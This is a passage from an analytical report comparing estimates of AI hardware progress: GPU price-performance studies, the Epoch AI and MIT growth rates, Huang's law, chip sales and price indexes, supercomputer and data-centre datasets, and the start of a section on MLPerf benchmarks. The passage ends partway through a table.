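The next six points of the gap are harder to explain because the samples and dates both differ. In Bergal's launch-price data, no card had beaten the 2017 record of 3 cents per GFLOP/s by January 2020, and those flat years at the end lower the fitted rate. Bergal searched for a cheaper card and offered a $20 bounty to a Facebook group of about 750 people, but nobody claimed it. Inflation doesn't help explain the gap, because Bergal adjusted for it and adjusting the later study too would widen the gap.

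The gap between the last two rows comes from using street prices. Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from PassMark and dropped the cheapest 5% in each ten-day period to exclude brief offers on a few cards. In early 2011 the cheapest FP32 performance cost about 13.5 cents per GFLOP/s at launch prices but only 10 cents at street prices, because older cards had become cheaper. The Radeon HD 5850, for example, had launched at $259 and sold for $184.90. The street series therefore started from a lower price. If street prices were about the same as launch prices by 2020, the lower starting point alone would reduce growth by 3.4% a year in logarithmic terms, which is almost the entire gap.

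Bergal preferred the street-price estimate because it is closer to what buyers paid. That seems right for forecasting what an individual buyer can get for a thousand dollars. Launch prices are better for measuring how fast chip makers improve their products, since discounts on old cards depend on stocks and competition as well as technology. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's larger sample also makes their rate less dependent on a few record-setting cards.

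The two studies also disagree about FP16. Bergal estimated a tenfold gain in 8 to 10 years for ordinary FP16 arithmetic and in 4 to 4.5 years for fused multiply-add, the combined operation that tensor cores perform. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between FP16 and FP32, and objected that the faster estimate rests on nine data points. Bergal's five-year period also included the introduction of tensor cores, which caused a one-off jump of about threefold in this measure, so the trend is a poor guide to later years.

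### Wrong, missing and temporary prices

Launch prices barely distort a growth rate if shops always charge the same percentage above or below them, but they can distort it if that percentage changes. Bergal found that street prices rose in 2017, when people were buying GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, but ending the series in 2016 only shortened the estimated time for a tenfold improvement from 17 years to 16. In 2021, the final year of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, shortages pushed the prices of many gaming cards far above list, so buyers often could not get the last cards in their sample at launch prices.

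The same thing has happened in 2026 because of a shortage of memory chips. TechSpot (2026) compared the lowest in-stock price of each card in ten countries in July with its launch price, allowing for tax and exchange rates. Cards cost 16% more than at launch on average, and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 cost 94% more. In the United States, the price of the RTX 5090 rose from $2,500 in November 2025 to $3,980. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, a 16% markup cancels about half a year of progress and a 94% markup cancels more than two years.

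Prices also vary by country. In the United States, the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti cost 33% more than its launch price, compared with an average of 22% more across the ten countries. Graphics cards in Australia cost slightly less than their launch prices overall. Bergal suspected that PassMark's prices came only from American shops.

Larger collections of street prices contain more mistakes. Bergal checked the PassMark data against 319,147 prices from comparison sites and found cheap offers for AMD's FirePro S7150 dated 2014, two years before the card came out. Such errors especially affect a series based on the lowest price at each date, because a single false low price can set a record.

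Data centre cards are the hardest to price because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, Nvidia usually announces no retail price for them and large buyers negotiate their own deals. The researchers collected data on 102 Nvidia data centre GPUs released up to 2025 but had to leave about a third out of their per-dollar results. For the rest, FP32 performance per dollar, counting tensor cores where a card has them, rose by 31% a year. This is close to the 33% for all GPUs in the 2022 study, but partly by coincidence, because both performance and prices rose much faster for the data centre cards. Their launch prices rose by about 15% a year, compared with less than 2% for the cards in the earlier study.

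None of these catalogues records how many of each card people bought, so a failed product counts as much as a best-seller. Epoch AI has since combined sales and price data for 24 AI chips, but for most of them it uses the same price in every quarter, which misses any later discounts.

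## Datasets of AI accelerators and two conflicting growth rates

Two newer datasets cover the chips that AI developers use and include the tensor-core speeds that FP32 figures leave out. From these data, Epoch AI estimates growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT estimate it at 62%.

### What Epoch AI's dataset covers

Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) is a public, downloadable table that Epoch updates daily. It had over 100 accelerators at its launch and over 180 by November 2026. It includes a chip if developers trained a notable AI model on it, or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. It also includes chips whose description, number formats or product family make clear that they were designed for this work. It leaves out CPUs, although the distinction is not always clear. For example, it includes Sunway's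 SW26010-Pro, which runs the Chinese supercomputer OceanLight without GPUs.

Epoch AI lists the datasheet speeds of ordinary and tensor cores in separate fields. The A100, for example, does 78 TFLOP/s in FP16 on its ordinary cores and 310 on its tensor cores. TF32, a 19-bit tensor-core format that AI programs use in place of FP32, also has its own field. Prices are launch prices in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and exclude bulk discounts.

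A chip may support a number format even if the field for it is empty. The A100 has no entry for 4-bit integers, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found 4-bit integer speeds for chips of its generation.

One dataset field partly corrects for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The A100's value is about 5,000 trillion using either its 8-bit speed (620 trillion × 8) or its 16-bit speed (310 trillion × 16). US export controls use the same measure, and the A100 is just over their 2022 threshold of 4,800 trillion.

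Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides Epoch's FP32 performance figures by launch price in 2024 dollars. According to its notes, the chart leaves out low-precision speeds, running costs and gains from better software. Leaving out low precision can reverse a comparison. Nvidia's B200 does 62 TFLOP/s in FP32 and the older H100 does 67, so at equal prices the newer chip would look like slightly worse value, but the B200 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in FP16 on tensor cores.

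### How Epoch gets 36% a year

The 36% figure comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). The data behind the chart now include 84 FP16 entries, from Nvidia's P100 (2016) to its Blackwell Ultra (2025). A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of their performance has a slope of 0.308 a year, which is equivalent to annual growth of about 36% and so matches the paper's figure.

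These 84 entries should be speeds without tensor cores, but for eight of them Epoch AI lists the same number in the tensor field. The FP16 entry rises 17-fold from the H100 (130 TFLOP/s) to the next generation's B200 (2,200 TFLOP/s), while the FP32 speed falls slightly, so the B200's FP16 figure is almost certainly a tensor speed. Some of the eight, such as Amazon's Trainium1, are dedicated AI chips that may not have a separate non-tensor speed. Without the eight entries, the fitted growth rate falls to about 27% a year.

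A line fitted to the tensor field's 59 entries, which start in 2017, rises by about 33% a year. Performance in Epoch's data has therefore grown by roughly 30% a year for each type of core. The fits count some chips many times. Nvidia's V100, for example, has ten FP16 entries, for versions that differ mainly in memory and connectors.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates are similar. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used data on 47 accelerators and found that FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years. Memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every 4 years, and FP32 performance per watt doubled every 3 years. When Epoch AI launched the database, it gave a lower growth rate of around 20% a year for raw operations per second, and described tensor cores and shorter number formats as sources of additional gains.

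Those further gains are large. In the 2023 data, a chip's tensor FP16 speed averaged about 8 times its FP32 speed, and on the H100 it was 15 times. Epoch left these gains out of the trend because they came in jumps and because it had tensor FP16 figures for only eight chips.

Epoch AI's later *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, rather than every three as estimated earlier. It covers only leading chips, and the examples it gives are tensor speeds, so the faster rate does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

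### The MIT study of Nvidia's data centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data centre GPUs, from 2007 to 2025, because they consider these by far the most widely used AI chips. They argue that a trend across all accelerators gives too much weight to chips that few people use. They plan to publish the data as part of an MIT processor database.

One exponential trend was fitted to all 102 GPUs and another to the best GPU of each year. Doubling times in years are in brackets.

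| Growth a year | All 102 GPUs | Best of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62.3% (1.43) | 68.7% (1.32) |
| FP32 | 51.4% (1.67) | 57.8% (1.52) |
| FP64, chips with many FP64 cores | 40.1% (2.05) | 41.2% (2.01) |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 cores | 20.1% (3.79) | – |
| Memory size | 23.4% (3.29) | 29.8% (2.66) |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% (3.41) | 29.6% (2.68) |
| Launch price | 14.8% (5.03) | 22.7% (3.39) |
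| Power | 4.6% (15) | 8.6% (8.45) |

The speeds are theoretical peaks at the boost clock. Nvidia's recent documents are less complete than its older ones, so Del Sozzo and colleagues worked out the figures for the newest chips, including the B200 and B300, from the specifications of multi-GPU systems. The power figures are design limits for cooling, typically about two thirds of a chip's maximum power draw.

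The FP64 results are split into two groups because Nvidia builds two kinds of chip. One version of its 2020 design has 32 FP64 cores in each block of the chip, and another, derived from graphics cards, has 2. The 40% rate describes recent progress poorly. Nvidia's FP64 performance peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300, its top chip of 2025, has so few FP64 cores that it belongs in the slower group, so the decline doesn't lower the faster group's trend. AMD's top chip of the same year is 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64.

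The slow growth of memory bandwidth matters more for AI. The first GPU in the study, the Tesla C870, could do 0.35 TFLOP/s and move 76.8 gigabytes a second, so a program needed to do about 4.5 operations per byte to reach the chip's full speed. The B300 does 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16 and moves 7,700 gigabytes a second, so a program needs to do 292 operations per byte. A program limited entirely by memory bandwidth would run about 100 times as fast on the B300 as on the C870, although peak speed rose 6,400-fold.

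### Where the difference comes from

Del Sozzo and colleagues say their rates are much higher than Epoch's because Epoch includes many other kinds of chip and puts tensor speeds in a separate series. Comparing the first and last GPUs in Del Sozzo's data, the C870 and the B300, can show which reason matters more. The comparison keeps the C870's speed at 0.35 TFLOP/s and changes only how the B300's speed is measured. The B300's figure of 80 TFLOP/s for ordinary cores comes from Epoch's table.

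| Measure of the B300 | TFLOP/s | Gain since 2007 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 80 | 230-fold | 35% |
| TF32, tensor cores | 1,125 | 3,200-fold | 57% |
| FP16, tensor cores | 2,250 | 6,400-fold | 63% |
| FP16, tensor cores, sparse | 4,500 | 13,000-fold | 69% |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 14,000 | 40,000-fold | 80% |

Nvidia's flagship improved by 35% a year on ordinary cores, almost exactly Epoch's rate. Switching to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers raises the rate for the same two chips to 63%, which is the MIT rate. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the close match suggests that the treatment of tensor cores and precision explains nearly all of the disagreement.

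The growth rate depends somewhat on which chips are counted. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote Epoch's FP32 trend as 28% a year, which is 7 percentage points below the flagship rate in the table. They also cite the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found 23% a year for Nvidia and AMD GPUs of every class, without tensor cores. Leaving out makers other than Nvidia doesn't necessarily raise the rate, though. AMD's best chip had a fifth of the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best in 2017 and was 12% faster than Nvidia's in 2025, so AMD's flagships improved more quickly over those years.

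The measured growth rate depends on whether the series includes tensor cores. Nvidia added FP16 tensor cores in 2017 and TF32 ones in 2020, and the MIT series switches to tensor-core performance at those dates. From the P100 of 2016 to the H100 of 2022, FP16 performance rose 6-fold on ordinary cores (33% a year) and 47-fold with the switch to tensor cores (82% a year).

The argument for combining tensor cores and other cores in one series is that they compete for space on the chip, so a maker can give up some of one kind to get more of the other. This seems right for AI work, because a buyer who needs to multiply matrices is unlikely to choose the slower cores. However, the combined series includes gains that don't help programs that can't use tensor cores.

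Epoch's 16-bit series starts in 2016, with the first Nvidia chips that had FP16 hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues start theirs in 2007 and use FP32 speeds for chips without FP16 hardware, so their trend includes the gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. This is defensible, since someone who needed only 16 bits in 2010 would have had to run the program in FP32. Their FP32 series is harder to defend, because it counts speeds in the 19-bit TF32 format as full FP32 speeds.

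Counting only the best GPU of each year raises growth in FP16 performance from 62% to 69%. This can't explain the gap between Epoch's main figure and the MIT group's, since both are based on all the chips in their data. The choice matters more for performance per dollar. The best chips' prices rose faster, and their performance per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the whole range.

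The 36% and 62% growth rates are both for dense arithmetic. Counting the doubled speeds that Nvidia has quoted for sparse data since 2020 would raise the MIT rate from 62% to 73% a year, because a trend line treats that one-time doubling as part of the annual growth.

### Ten years at each rate

Over ten years, a doubling time of 2.3 years gives a gain of about 20-fold, and growth of 62.3% a year gives 127-fold.

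Neither growth rate matches the past decade. Nvidia's M40, from late 2015, did 6.8 TFLOP/s in FP32 and had no FP16 hardware. Ten years later, the B300 reached about 12 times that speed on ordinary FP32 cores and 330 times on FP16 tensor cores. The tensor-core gain is well above 127-fold because the switches to 16 bits and to tensor cores both happened within the decade.

Nvidia can't make those switches again. From the V100, its first GPU with tensor cores, to the B300, dense FP16 performance rose 18-fold in eight years, or 42% a year. That includes a doubling from counting two large pieces of silicon as one GPU. Without it, growth was 31% a year. At 42% a year, performance would rise about 34-fold over the next ten years, much closer to Epoch's 20-fold than to 127-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue, because many of the gains came from short-term measures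 such as lower precision and multi-chip packages.

The MIT rate therefore better reflects what Nvidia's data centre customers gained on AI work between 2007 and 2025. Epoch's rate is the safer starting point for forecasts and for programs that stay on one type of core, and its data are better suited to comparing makers. Both rates describe peak speeds, but AI training typically uses 20% to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch's 2023 report.

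### Huang's law

Nvidia's own figures are higher still. At a trade show in 2024, the company presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on the B200, which is 138% a year. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, has no fixed definition. A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, defined it as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, which requires growth of only 41% a year.

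But the P100 figure is for dense 16-bit arithmetic and the B200 figure is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Dividing 20,000 by 2 for sparsity and by 4 for precision gives 2,500, which is also the dense FP16 speed that Epoch lists for the fastest version of the chip. The like-for-like gain is 132-fold, or 84% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the law's high rate to the mixed precisions and the small number of chips. The choice of years also raises the rate, because the comparison starts in 2016, a year before tensor cores arrived, and so spreads their effect over 8 years instead of 18. This accounts for most of the remaining gap between 84% and the 69% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' own series of top chips.

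Nvidia's chief scientist has been open about where the gains came from. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, broke down a 1,000-fold gain over ten years as follows:

- Shorter number formats gave 16-fold.
- More complex instructions, including those for tensor cores, gave 12.5-fold.
- Better manufacturing gave 2.5-fold.
- Sparsity gave 2-fold.

The axis of Dally's chart is labelled 8-bit integer operations, but the first value, 3.94 trillion per second for the K20X of 2012, is that chip's speed in 32-bit floating point (FP32).

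In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years and explained the first two factors in terms of energy. Multiplying two numbers means combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. On Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the 16-bit multiplication and addition it specifies take only 1.5. A tensor-core instruction specifies 64 multiplications and additions, which together take 110 picojoules. Including the instruction, the energy for each multiplication and addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, about 14-fold, which is close to the 12.5-fold gain in Dally's breakdown.

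Manufacturing contributed a 3-fold gain over the 12 years, or about 10% a year. Epoch gives manufacturing a larger role and names rising transistor counts as one of the main causes of its 36% growth rate. In its 2023 data, transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, or grew 27% a year. The two accounts measure different things, because Dally counts only the gain in performance per watt, and a chip with more transistors can also be larger or use more power.

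Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that Dally expects the law to hold, with help from still simpler number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Redesigned circuits can also increase speed. Nvidia quotes a 4-bit speed for Blackwell Ultra that is three times its 8-bit speed, where halving the bits would normally only double it. But number formats can shrink only so far. Between 2016 and 2024, the formats in Nvidia's comparison shrank from 16 bits to 4, one halving every four years. At that pace they would reach a single bit by 2032.

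## Estimates of AI chip sales and computing clusters

Catalogues of GPUs and AI accelerators count each chip model once, so they show what was for sale in a given year but not how much performance buyers got per dollar. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 but accounted for under 3% of spending on AI chips. Nvidia's GB300, with less than half the v6e's performance per dollar, accounted for 53%. The five chips that Epoch lists by name average 3.07 times the H100's performance per dollar when counted equally, and 2.31 times when weighted by spending.

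### From revenue to numbers of chips

Few chip companies publish how many chips they sell. Epoch's chip sales data give quarterly estimates instead, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these data describes a different route for each company:

- Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and comments on how it divides between products. Epoch divides each product's revenue by an estimated price. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that is roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips.
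- Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in 2024. Removing networking products and Broadcom's other big customer, Meta, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A v6e costs about $1,750 to make, and at a 60% margin Google pays a little over $4,000.
- AMD combines its AI chips with server CPUs in its accounts, but it said that the AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Epoch estimates how that revenue divides between quarters and models.
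- Amazon said in February 2026 that it had over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place.
- For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts. Their estimates for its main AI chip in 2024 run from 200,000 to 450,000 units, and Epoch uses about 400,000.
- Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, gives its unit sales in its annual report. Epoch subtracts the cheap embedded chips, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips for 2025.

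Figures from Nvidia's chief executive provide a check on the largest of these estimates. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below his figure, which is close for a method that uses only revenue and press reports of prices.

Amazon's disclosure, by contrast, suggested that Epoch's estimate was too high. Epoch had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In a note beside the January 2026 figures in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. Epoch cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March, according to its *Changelog*. It had assumed that two large campuses in Indiana and Mississippi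 held less than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, when they probably held about three quarters.

To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures sales in H100-equivalents, using peak dense speeds from chip datasheets. A Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an A100 as 0.32. For most estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The figures cover chips delivered to customers, who may take months to install them, and Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips.

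By this measure, the companies covered had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. The total grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Quarterly sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total has grown faster because it still reflects the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total would gradually fall to the same rate.

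### A price index weighted by spending

In 2026 Epoch combined these sales estimates with prices to calculate how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ(units × operations per second × bits per number) ÷ Σ(units × price)

The top line is the total peak performance of all the chips sold in the quarter, and the bottom line is the total buyers paid for them. Epoch weights each speed by its number of bits, as US export controls do. The table shows the first and last quarters of the series. Values are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars.

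| Chip | Value, early 2023 | Spending | Value, late 2025 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | – | – |
| H100 and H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GB200 | – | – | 1.76 | 15.51 |
| GB300 | – | – | 2.33 | 32.03 |
| Trainium2 | – | – | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| TPU v6e | – | – | 5.88 | 1.63 |
| Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 2.42 | 9.00 |
| All chips | 0.92 | 3.78 | 2.32 | 60.12 |

The average for the first quarter of 2023 is (0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) ÷ 3.78 = 0.92. The same calculation gives 2.32 for the last quarter of 2025. Between the two quarters, spending rose 16-fold and value for money rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got 40 times as much performance. Part of the rise in spending reflects wider coverage, since the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024.

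The first and last quarters are 2.75 years apart, so growth between them was (2.32 ÷ 0.92)^(1/2.75) − 1, or 40% a year. Epoch reports 49%, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, because it fitted a line to the logarithms of the values for all 12 quarters. Repeating the fit with the published figures also gives 49%. The fitted line rises from 0.71 to 2.14. The first actual value is 29% above the line and the last is only 9% above it, so joining the endpoints gives a flatter slope.

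The average was unusually high in the first quarter of 2023 because cheap Google chips made up a large share of a small market. By the second quarter it had dropped to 0.87. From then to the end of 2025, it grew 48% a year, almost the same as the fitted rate.

Neither rate describes a typical year. Value for money grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, although buyers were replacing A100s with much faster H100s. An H100 was 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but cost 2.5 times as much, so a dollar bought 27% more performance. Google's share of spending also fell. Then Nvidia began selling the H20, a slower chip designed to meet US export rules for China, whose value for money was 0.31. The H20 accounted for 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 and by itself lowered the average by 7%.

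The GB200, a Blackwell chip with nearly twice the value of the H100, arrived in late 2024. The switch to Blackwell more than doubled the average in a year, from 1.03 in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.27 in the third quarter of 2025. The average rose only 2% in the next quarter because most buyers had already switched.

Epoch's interval is probably too narrow because it comes from randomly resampling the 12 quarters, even though neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices. The series covers only two changes of chip generation, one slow and one fast. A few flat quarters before the next generation would lower the trend, and an early start to that generation's sales would raise it.

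### What the index assumes

The index uses what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers for their chips, but what customers pay for Nvidia's, which includes a gross margin of around 75%. At the same margin, Google would sell the v6e for $16,400, four times its cost of $4,100. The chip's index value would then fall from 5.88 to 1.47, below the GB200's, so its large lead in the table comes more from excluding this margin than from better hardware.

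This has hardly affected the growth rate so far, because Nvidia's chips dominate spending throughout. It could matter more from 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of that year than in the second, with twice the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a tenth of all spending had moved from the GB300 to the v6e in late 2025, the index would have risen by 15% without any chip becoming faster or cheaper. Google would have saved money, but a company that had to buy from Nvidia would have gained nothing.

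Only the H100's price changes over the series, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Any price cuts missing from the series probably have little effect on the index, because buyers move to new chips so quickly. If the GB200 had become 10% cheaper by late 2025, the index would be about 2% higher. An error in the price of the dominant chip has a larger effect. Epoch's evidence is consistent with a GB300 price anywhere from $38,000 to $49,000, which would put the last quarter's index between about 2.15 and 2.46.

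The treatment of precision is more doubtful. Multiplying operations by their bit width counts two 8-bit operations, or four 4-bit ones, as one 16-bit operation. For most chips the choice of format doesn't affect the score, but the GB300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so its score is 1.5 times as high in 4-bit. Epoch must have used the 4-bit speed, because at the 8-bit speed the chip would have to cost about $28,000 to reach a value of 2.33.

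At 8-bit speeds, the GB300's value is about 1.55, lower than the older GB200's 1.76. Epoch's own H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speeds, are the same for both chips. The GB300's additional memory, about 100 gigabytes, may have been a good reason for buyers to pay more for it, but the index doesn't account for memory.

Google's TPU v4 raises the index at the other end of the series. It is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, so it counts for twice as much in the index as in H100-equivalents. The next table shows the index recalculated with only the Nvidia chips that Epoch lists separately, and then with every chip at its 8-bit speed. The 8-bit figures are approximate.

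| Version | Early 2023 | Late 2025 | Growth a year between them | Fitted growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 0.92 | 2.32 | 40% | 49% |
| Nvidia only | 0.75 | 2.13 | 46% | 48% |
| All chips at 8-bit speed | 0.80 | 1.91 | 37% | 44% |

All three fitted rates are within Epoch's interval, so the main result holds. They are also well above the 31% to 33% a year that the GPU catalogues show for FP32 performance per dollar. The comparison is rough because those studies cover 15 years or more and count little or none of the gain from shorter number formats.

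Peak speed may also be the wrong measure for companies that mainly run finished models. A separate Epoch index accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides data on where AI chips went and how many work together, which sales figures don't show. It compiles 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, most of them from company announcements, news reports and TOP500 entries with many GPUs. TOP500 alone would not have been enough because it omits most AI clusters. A system qualifies if it uses AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the largest known system when it opened. Epoch maintains the dataset under the name GPU Clusters.

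Each entry has two ratings, which Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* explains. Status records whether the cluster is planned, running or closed, and certainty records how likely it is to exist in roughly the form described. Pilz and colleagues used only running systems with high certainty, which left 389. They then fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened:

- Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7.
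- The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Together these give 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.
- Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power 2.0-fold.

The record itself grew more slowly than this trend. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Hopper-generation chips. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips and each was 7.9 times as fast, so it was 57 times as fast overall. That is growth of 93% a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the increase would have been nearly 300-fold.

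The gap arises because Summit was far ahead of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and could not tell whether they had missed large systems from the following years. Their 2.5-fold rate reflects how the leading group caught up with and then passed a few exceptional government machines. A footnote gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high, but the main text correctly states that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit.

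The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Google's machines are especially hard to find because the company rarely says where it puts its TPUs. Chinese entries are anonymous and have rounded specifications. The United States has about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China 15%. Epoch's newer estimates from customs records are similar, with 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. This suggests that the clusters Pilz and colleagues missed are spread across countries much like the ones they found.

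### Data centres seen from above

Epoch's data centre hub depends less on what companies choose to announce. Its researchers look for sites in satellite images, then estimate their size from the cooling equipment outside the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the hub sets out the steps:

power for computing = cooling units × capacity of each ÷ an allowance for other heat

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power of each chip × an allowance for the rest of the server and network)

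Permits help check the estimates. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They calculated almost the same capacity from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible cooling fans.

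The largest known site in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Its size is unusually well documented in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. According to a company filing, the first group of chips consists of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of power for computing. Epoch multiplied this power by 1.14 to allow for networking and other equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, the group is equivalent to 278,000 H100s. Satellite images from September 2025 show 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By June 2026 the site had an estimated 440,000 chips, or 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

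At the end of November, Epoch AI's *Data centers* raised its figures for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. Until then, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had been the largest by power. On 6 November, Epoch had described a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia as having 7% of Colossus 2's capacity; the new figure lowers that share to 5.5%.

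A site's chip type is often harder to establish than its power. In early November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. Epoch had assumed that the site used only one Huawei model, then revised this to a mixture that included over 80,000 of Nvidia's slow H20s. The power figure is therefore safer to use for sites without a disclosed chip type.

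Cost figures need even more caution because Epoch calculates them by multiplying each site's electrical power for computing by $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of the site's chips or opening date. Dividing a site's performance by its listed cost therefore measures only performance per watt and cannot show whether computing became cheaper.

Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold rise each year. Epoch AI's list of record holders starts with a Google campus at 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the lead has changed repeatedly since. Capacity at the largest site has grown faster than the 2.5-fold annual rate for AI supercomputers, but the two figures cover different years and use different definitions. Pilz and colleagues counted only chips on one continuous campus, while in the hub, buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart can count as one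 data centre even if no network connects them. One AI model therefore could not necessarily train on all the chips at a record-holding site.

The hub listed 99 sites at the end of November, with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch estimates that the hub covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The world total in that calculation comes from the chip sales data, and the hub also uses estimates of who owns which chips to guess what many buildings contain. The two datasets are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Company disclosures, such as Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips, are a much better test.

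## MLPerf and other tests of AI hardware at work

MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, times real AI models on real systems. Sales estimates and price indexes for AI chips use theoretical peak speed, which doesn't measure how much work the chips do when they run a model. MLPerf results often differ from the speeds on chip datasheets, partly because programmers keep finding ways to make chips already on sale run models faster.

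### What MLPerf times

The training test measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. A change that speeds up each training step but makes the model learn less from it may therefore not shorten the total time. That time also depends heavily on how many chips the entrant used. In version 6.0, the round of June 2026, NVIDIA reports 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips (about 965 chip-hours) for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, and 0.4 minutes on 512 chips (about 3.4 chip-hours) for a light adjustment of the smaller Llama 2 70B. Even the longer run is only a small part of the computation needed to train such a model fully.

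A separate test covers inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. For language models the score is usually in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and the system must respond within set limits, which are tighter still in the interactive scenario. NVIDIA lists these scores for two language models in Inference v6.0, from April 2026:

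| Tokens per second | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 | 1,046,150 |
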